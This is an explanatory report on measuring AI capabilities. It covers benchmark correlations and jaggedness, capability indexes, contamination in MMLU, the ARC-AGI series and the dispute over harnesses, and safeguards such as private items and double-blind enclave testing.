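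Epoch AI suggests that the first component may be large because one underlying ability improves everything, or because developers are working on many unrelated abilities at once, since customers want all of them. Both explanations would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI sees the second component as slight evidence for the explanation based on developers' choices, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

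### How both findings can be true

The ADeLe Team argues that it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that they are jagged. The team is right that one to three factors can't be a complete list of a model's abilities. But a strong general factor and marked jaggedness can exist together, because the factor describes differences between models, while jaggedness describes differences between one model's abilities.

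| | Mathematics | Science | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest model | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Middle model | 60% | 65% | 50% |
| Newest model | 95% | 90% | 65% |
| Average person | 35% | 40% | 97% |

Among the three models, scores on every pair of tests have a correlation above 0.99, so a single component accounts for nearly all the variation. Yet the newest model is 60 points ahead of people in mathematics and 32 points behind them at counting. A correlation compares each score with the models' average on that test, so it doesn't show that all the models count badly.

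The choice of benchmarks also hides unevenness. Developers work hard on mathematics, coding and science, and many benchmarks cover the same subjects. An ability that nobody tests can't weaken the general factor. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when top models do badly on them, which would create a bias in the other direction. It suggests giving models an unusual benchmark that was not in their training data, to see whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders can't see the training data, so they can't easily tell which benchmarks are unusual.

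Correlations between benchmarks also shrink when the models are similar in strength. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73 across all models, and a buyer is considering a few leading models whose scores on the first benchmark vary only a third as much. If the relationship is linear with the same scatter throughout, the correlation among those models is about 0.34. A general score may therefore be little help in choosing between two models from 2026, even if it easily separates them from GPT-4.

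### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the general factor to place models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability increases. This allows comparisons between models released years apart, even after the older benchmarks have become too easy.

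On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162. The difference is far larger than the uncertainty of about three to five points either way. GPT-5.5 Pro also scores 162 after rounding, so we can't tell from the index which of the two newer models is ahead.

A single scale like this can't represent jaggedness, because it puts benchmarks in the same order of difficulty for everyone. In the invented table, counting would have to be easier than mathematics to fit the people's scores, but harder to fit the newest model's. The index also didn't show the 17-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's own work.

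The size of a point on the index depends partly on the statistical model. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. The ADeLe Team adds that the scale can shift as new models and benchmarks are added. The index is useful for tracking broad progress or shortlisting models, but a buyer still has to test those models on the abilities the job needs.

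### What to report

A report should begin with the profile, listing for each ability the model's score, the margin of error, the number of item families used and the score of a described group of people. A tester can group related abilities to shorten a long list, but the separate scores should remain available. Grouping two abilities makes sense only if models that are weak at one are usually weak at the other and users need both for the same tasks.

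A tester who also wants an overall score should base the weights on actual use where possible, publish them, and recalculate the total with other reasonable weights. If any of these put a different model first, the total can't settle which model is better. When failure at one ability would make a model unusable, it is better to set a minimum score for each ability before testing and report which minimums the model meets.

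A summary should name the ability with the lowest score, but that score tends to understate the model's true accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95% on each of ten abilities, and the tester uses 50 independent items for each. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 90% on average, by chance alone. The tester should measure the apparent weakness again with new items before reporting it.

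J can accompany the profile but shouldn't replace it, because two models with opposite strengths can have the same J. Anyone who publishes J should also list the tasks, the human groups, the clipping limit and the J of a perfect model. J can be compared between two versions of a model only if the tasks and the people stayed the same. Even then, readers need the profile to see whether the model became more even because its weak abilities improved or because its strong ones got worse.

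## Keeping the test informative after release

Reusing the same tasks makes scores comparable, but it also gives developers time to prepare for them. Suppose the booking company publishes its flexibility test and, a year later, a new model scores far higher than the old one. The new model may be more flexible. But the test items may also have leaked into its training data (contamination), or its developer may have trained it on thousands of similar conversations.

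### Three reasons a score can rise

To tell these apart, a tester can give both models two more sets of items. The first contains fresh variants, new items of the same kind and difficulty that neither model can have seen. Private items from the original test also work if they are as hard as the public ones and have stayed private. The second set tests the same ability in a form that developers have had no reason to train for, such as an unpublished card game whose rules change.

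| Cause of the higher score | Public items | Fresh variants | Untargeted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The items leaked | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| The developer trained on similar tasks | Rises | Rises | Little change |
| The ability improved | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Several causes usually act at once. Suppose the company has 200 items in each set and gets these results:

| | Old model | New model | Rise |
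|---|---|---|---|
| Public items | 55% | 85% | 30 points |
| Fresh variants | 54% | 62% | 8 points |
| Card game | 50% | 52% | 2 points |

The old model did about equally well on the public items and the fresh variants, so the two sets are probably about equally hard. Only 8 of the 30 points carried over to the fresh variants. The other 22 came from something specific to the published items, most likely a leak. The small rise of 2 points on the card game suggests that much of the 8 points came from practice with booking conversations. The tester shouldn't subtract 2 from 8, because a point on one test isn't worth the same as a point on another.

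If the items are independent, the 95% margin on the 22-point difference is about 13 points, so the public score is clearly inflated. The margin on the 8-point rise is almost 10 points, so the new model may not have improved at all. The company would need about 300 fresh variants to distinguish an 8-point rise from zero, or somewhat fewer if both models tend to fail the same variants.

If real customers' requests resemble those in the test, the company can plan on the new model handling about 62% of them, whether or not the improvement came from targeted training. The cause of the improvement matters to someone who wants to call the score "flexibility" and expects the model to do as well on other work.

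### Measuring contamination in MMLU

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, was for years the standard test of a model's knowledge. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) used three methods to check six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, for MMLU contamination.

They first searched the web for 513 of the questions, nine per subject. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five results, along with the correct answer, and 13.8% of the questions met this standard. Philosophy had the highest rate, at six out of nine, but with so few questions the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. A question's presence on the web doesn't prove that a model trained on it.

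Next, GPT-4o reworded 100 other questions. The models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on paraphrases, and to 54.5% when the new wording described people and things instead of naming them. Faulty or harder wording could explain part of these drops. GPT-4o itself did 9 points better on its own paraphrases. The 7-point drop to 54.5% also becomes 11.5 points when the paper's results are averaged by subject rather than by model, although both averages should cover the same answers.

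The third method hid either a wrong answer option or a word in the question and asked models to fill it in. It flagged a question if the model came close on either one, which happened for 72.5% of questions on average. That is a poor estimate of how many questions the models had memorised, because a fluent reader can often guess a missing word. Reproducing a wrong option word for word is better evidence of memorisation, and models did so for 14.2% of questions, though some wrong options are easy to guess too.

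One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, never reproduced an option or a word exactly. Reddy M and Karmakar see this as a special kind of memorisation. But R1 also got only 29.2% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, so the software may have misread its answers.

The study makes it likely that models had seen some of MMLU, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. The researchers estimated about 4 points by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, so they assumed the size of the effect. Measuring the effect would take new questions of the same difficulty.

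### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI series is a useful long-running example because its designers tried to guard against memorisation from the start. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns something new. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The test-taker works out the rule behind the change and applies it to another grid. Every task has a different rule, so remembering old ones shouldn't help.

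*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the test changed. The second version kept the grids but required several steps or rules at once. The third consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid, with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
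| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes per completed game |
| Early AI score | About 20% (2020 contest) | 24% (2025 contest) | 0.5% (best model at launch) |
| GPT-6.2 in November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The last row is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on the third version.

More than 400 untrained people tried the tasks for ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-3, 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. ARC Prize therefore says people can solve 100% of the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, this isn't the average person's score, because a game that only one person in five can finish has a 62% chance of qualifying.

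The scoring makes the difference larger. For each level, the designers divide a typical successful person's number of moves by the model's and square the result. A model that needs twice as many moves gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored about 48% on the public games by this measure. The models' scores at launch were still much lower, close to zero.

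Each new version of ARC was meant to stay solvable for people while giving the test-taker something unfamiliar. The foundation came to believe that developers had trained on ARC-like tasks, whether or not they meant to. A model can generate new grid puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the results, repeating this millions of times. It then needs little flexibility to solve a private puzzle of the same kind.

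As evidence, the foundation quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to the colours ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This makes it very likely that the training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score depended on that material.

ARC-AGI-3 therefore has only 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are harder and deliberately different. The designers also checked whether one program could solve two games and still be less than half as long as two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

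Making the private games different from the public ones protects against targeted training but makes leaks harder to detect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official test. That gap would suggest contamination if the two sets were matched, but here the public games may just be easier.

In late 2025, ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for $2.20 per task, while a system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% for $30. Games are far more expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best run with the standard setup cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each. The run with reasoning turned off cost even more, almost $50,000. Human testers cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

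### The dispute over scaffolding

A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. ARC-AGI-3 launched with a scaffold that gave the model a short prompt and no tools. The ARC Prize Foundation argued that testing a model with a purpose-built scaffold would measure the intelligence of the people who built the scaffold.

It supported this with a trial in which researchers built scaffolds for three public games, then ran them on other games. A scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Two games are a small sample, but they show that a scaffold can supply a strategy that works on one game but not another.

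OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the plain harness was distorting the results. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises long conversations instead of cutting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

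OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but the objection is good. Neither setting includes advice about games, and the human testers could remember what they were thinking a minute earlier.

ARC Prize now reports scores from two kinds of harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which it has to write its own notes, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize kept the standard harness to treat every developer's model alike, and because it thinks a truly general AI should manage with its own notes. The higher score is closer to what a customer would get, while the lower one shows how well the model decides what to write down.

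Other scaffolds are harder to classify. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that its agent system, AVO, had taken Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, and called the system general-purpose. Readers of any such claim should first check which games the system played, because the foundation has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. The best way to check whether a scaffold is general is to run it unchanged on tasks its builders had never seen.

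### Two readings of the rise

One reading is that models got much better at flexible reasoning. Models without long reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in early 2026, years after its tasks became public, so exposure alone was not enough to produce high scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on games designed to differ from the public ones. With OpenAI's memory features, the model also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which would be hard to do by random trial.

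Leaked items can't easily explain the contest results either, because entrants' systems run offline on tasks that outsiders don't see. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry a year later scored 91.25%. The winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%.

The other reading is that developers can train away any weakness within a year or two of someone naming it. The first version of ARC-AGI remained difficult for about five years. Models reached 90% on the second in 16 months and 99.9% on the third in about six months. They have also caught up with the small human sample on SimpleBench. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* takes this view in its title. The contest winners also fit this reading, since people built those systems specifically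 for ARC tasks.

Some models' scores suggest that skill at the grid puzzles doesn't carry over to the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. Training for the puzzles could explain the drop, but so could other differences between the tests. The games also require exploration and a long memory, and squaring the scores gives mediocre play a very low result.

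The evidence supports a real improvement at working out unfamiliar games with fixed rules, but there is much weaker evidence that the improvement extends to weaknesses nobody has named. Claude Fable 5.2 has nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 but still made mistakes in about a quarter of the families on Humanity's First Exam. That test measures different abilities, so the mistakes don't undermine the ARC score, but they do show that other weaknesses remained. ARC Prize says that its games don't represent the complexity of the real world and that Astra's score doesn't make it a general intelligence.

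A designer should assume that a test of a well-known weakness will be useful for a year or two, and should write replacement items before they are needed.

### Protections and what they cost

| Protection | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private items | Models learning the answers from the web | Leaks through the developer's servers | Outsiders can't check the items |
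| Generated items | Memorising particular items | Training on millions of generated lookalikes | Checking answers and difficulty |
| Retirement date | Years of exposure | Training before that date | Scores no longer comparable over time |
| Double-blind testing | The developer seeing the items | Training on similar tasks | Legal agreements and code review |

Private test sets are the most common protection. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones, according to the group's *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* A designer can also divide the private items by how exposed they are. ARC-AGI-3 uses 55 games to test models over the internet, which sends the games to the model developer's servers, and reserves another 55 for the offline contest.

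Keeping test items private doesn't stop a developer from testing many versions of a model and reporting the best score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a company that tried 27 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers, and published the top scorer. This inflates the score, as reporting the best of many prompts does. If the variants are equally good and luck moves each score by a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score will be about 4 points too high on average. Testers can reduce this inflation by limiting the number of attempts.

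Generating test items from an existing template takes little effort and protects well against leaks. It protects poorly against targeted training, because a model developer can write a generator too. Items designed by hand stay novel for longer but take more work to make. The ARC Prize Foundation had to set up its own game studio, and its developers often found it harder to think of new games than to program them.

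A designer can set a retirement date, announcing in advance when a test will stop counting. The designer can then publish the old items so that outsiders can check the answer key. But the new version may use a different scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured with two versions of its time horizon tests. If one model's horizon was twice as long as another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new version, so combining the two sets of results would make progress look faster than it was.

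The remedy is to run the same models on both versions. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch in the scale would take about 31 models, preferably a mix of weak and strong ones. With seven models, the comparison can reliably detect only a stretch of about 25% or more.

### How double-blind testing works

Even a private test becomes visible to a developer when someone sends it to the developer's model. The developer could instead hand over the model, but few companies will do that. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial that avoided both disclosures. AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own private prompts.

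The trial used a secure enclave, a protected environment that even the computer's owner can't look into. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end. The manufacturer also builds a secret into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. Anyone can check these signatures against the manufacturer's certificates.

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure, which works roughly like this:

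1. One side starts the enclave. The chip calculates a hash of the software inside, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs it.
2. Both sides compare the hash with the one they expect from the published source code. If it matches, they know which software will handle their data.
3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the prompts, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
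5. The enclave runs the test, releases only the agreed results and shuts down.

The fourth step is difficult because the code may contain trade secrets. The developer could hide part of it, but the hidden code might copy the prompts and send them out. The solution is to let hidden code use only approved functions that can't send data anywhere, such as adding two arrays of numbers. The evaluator then doesn't need to read the hidden part to know that it can't leak the prompts.

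The pilot fell short of this design in several ways. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and rewriting it with approved functions would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted the setup without being able to inspect all of it. Google's own services also signed and checked the report on the enclave's software. The basic guarantee assumes that the cloud provider won't conspire with the chip's manufacturer, but here the cloud provider, Google, had also developed the model. An evaluator who distrusts Google would want someone else to run the enclave and verify the report.

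The technology adds less than 5% to the computing work, but Trask and colleagues found that the legal agreements and code review were the bottleneck. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is also small enough to fit on one chip, while the largest models would need a cluster of enclaves. Still, this is a large step from a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. That trial used five rows of data and GPT-2, an old public model.

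Double-blind testing keeps test items hidden from the developer, so the evaluator can use them again. It can't show why a score rose, because a developer can train for a type of task without seeing the test. The evaluator still has to compare the result with one from a test the developer didn't train for.

### Using a saturated test to catch lost abilities

Five leading models from three developers all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They may be failing the same few tasks, which someone should check for errors. The test no longer separates these models, though it still separates weaker ones, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which scores 22.7%.

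A saturated test can also reveal abilities that a model has lost. Developers change models to make them cheaper, faster or safer, and a change can damage an existing ability, as with the successive Claude Opus releases whose counting got worse. When nearly every answer is normally right, a few extra mistakes are easy to notice. If a model's score falls from 99% to 97% on 1,000 independent items, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.2 points, so the loss is real. With 100 items, the margin would be almost 4 points, and the same drop could be chance.

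The booking company could rerun its flexibility test with the same prompt and settings whenever the supplier updates the model. The test should include some unpublished variants, because a model that has memorised the public items may keep answering them correctly after losing the ability they were meant to test.
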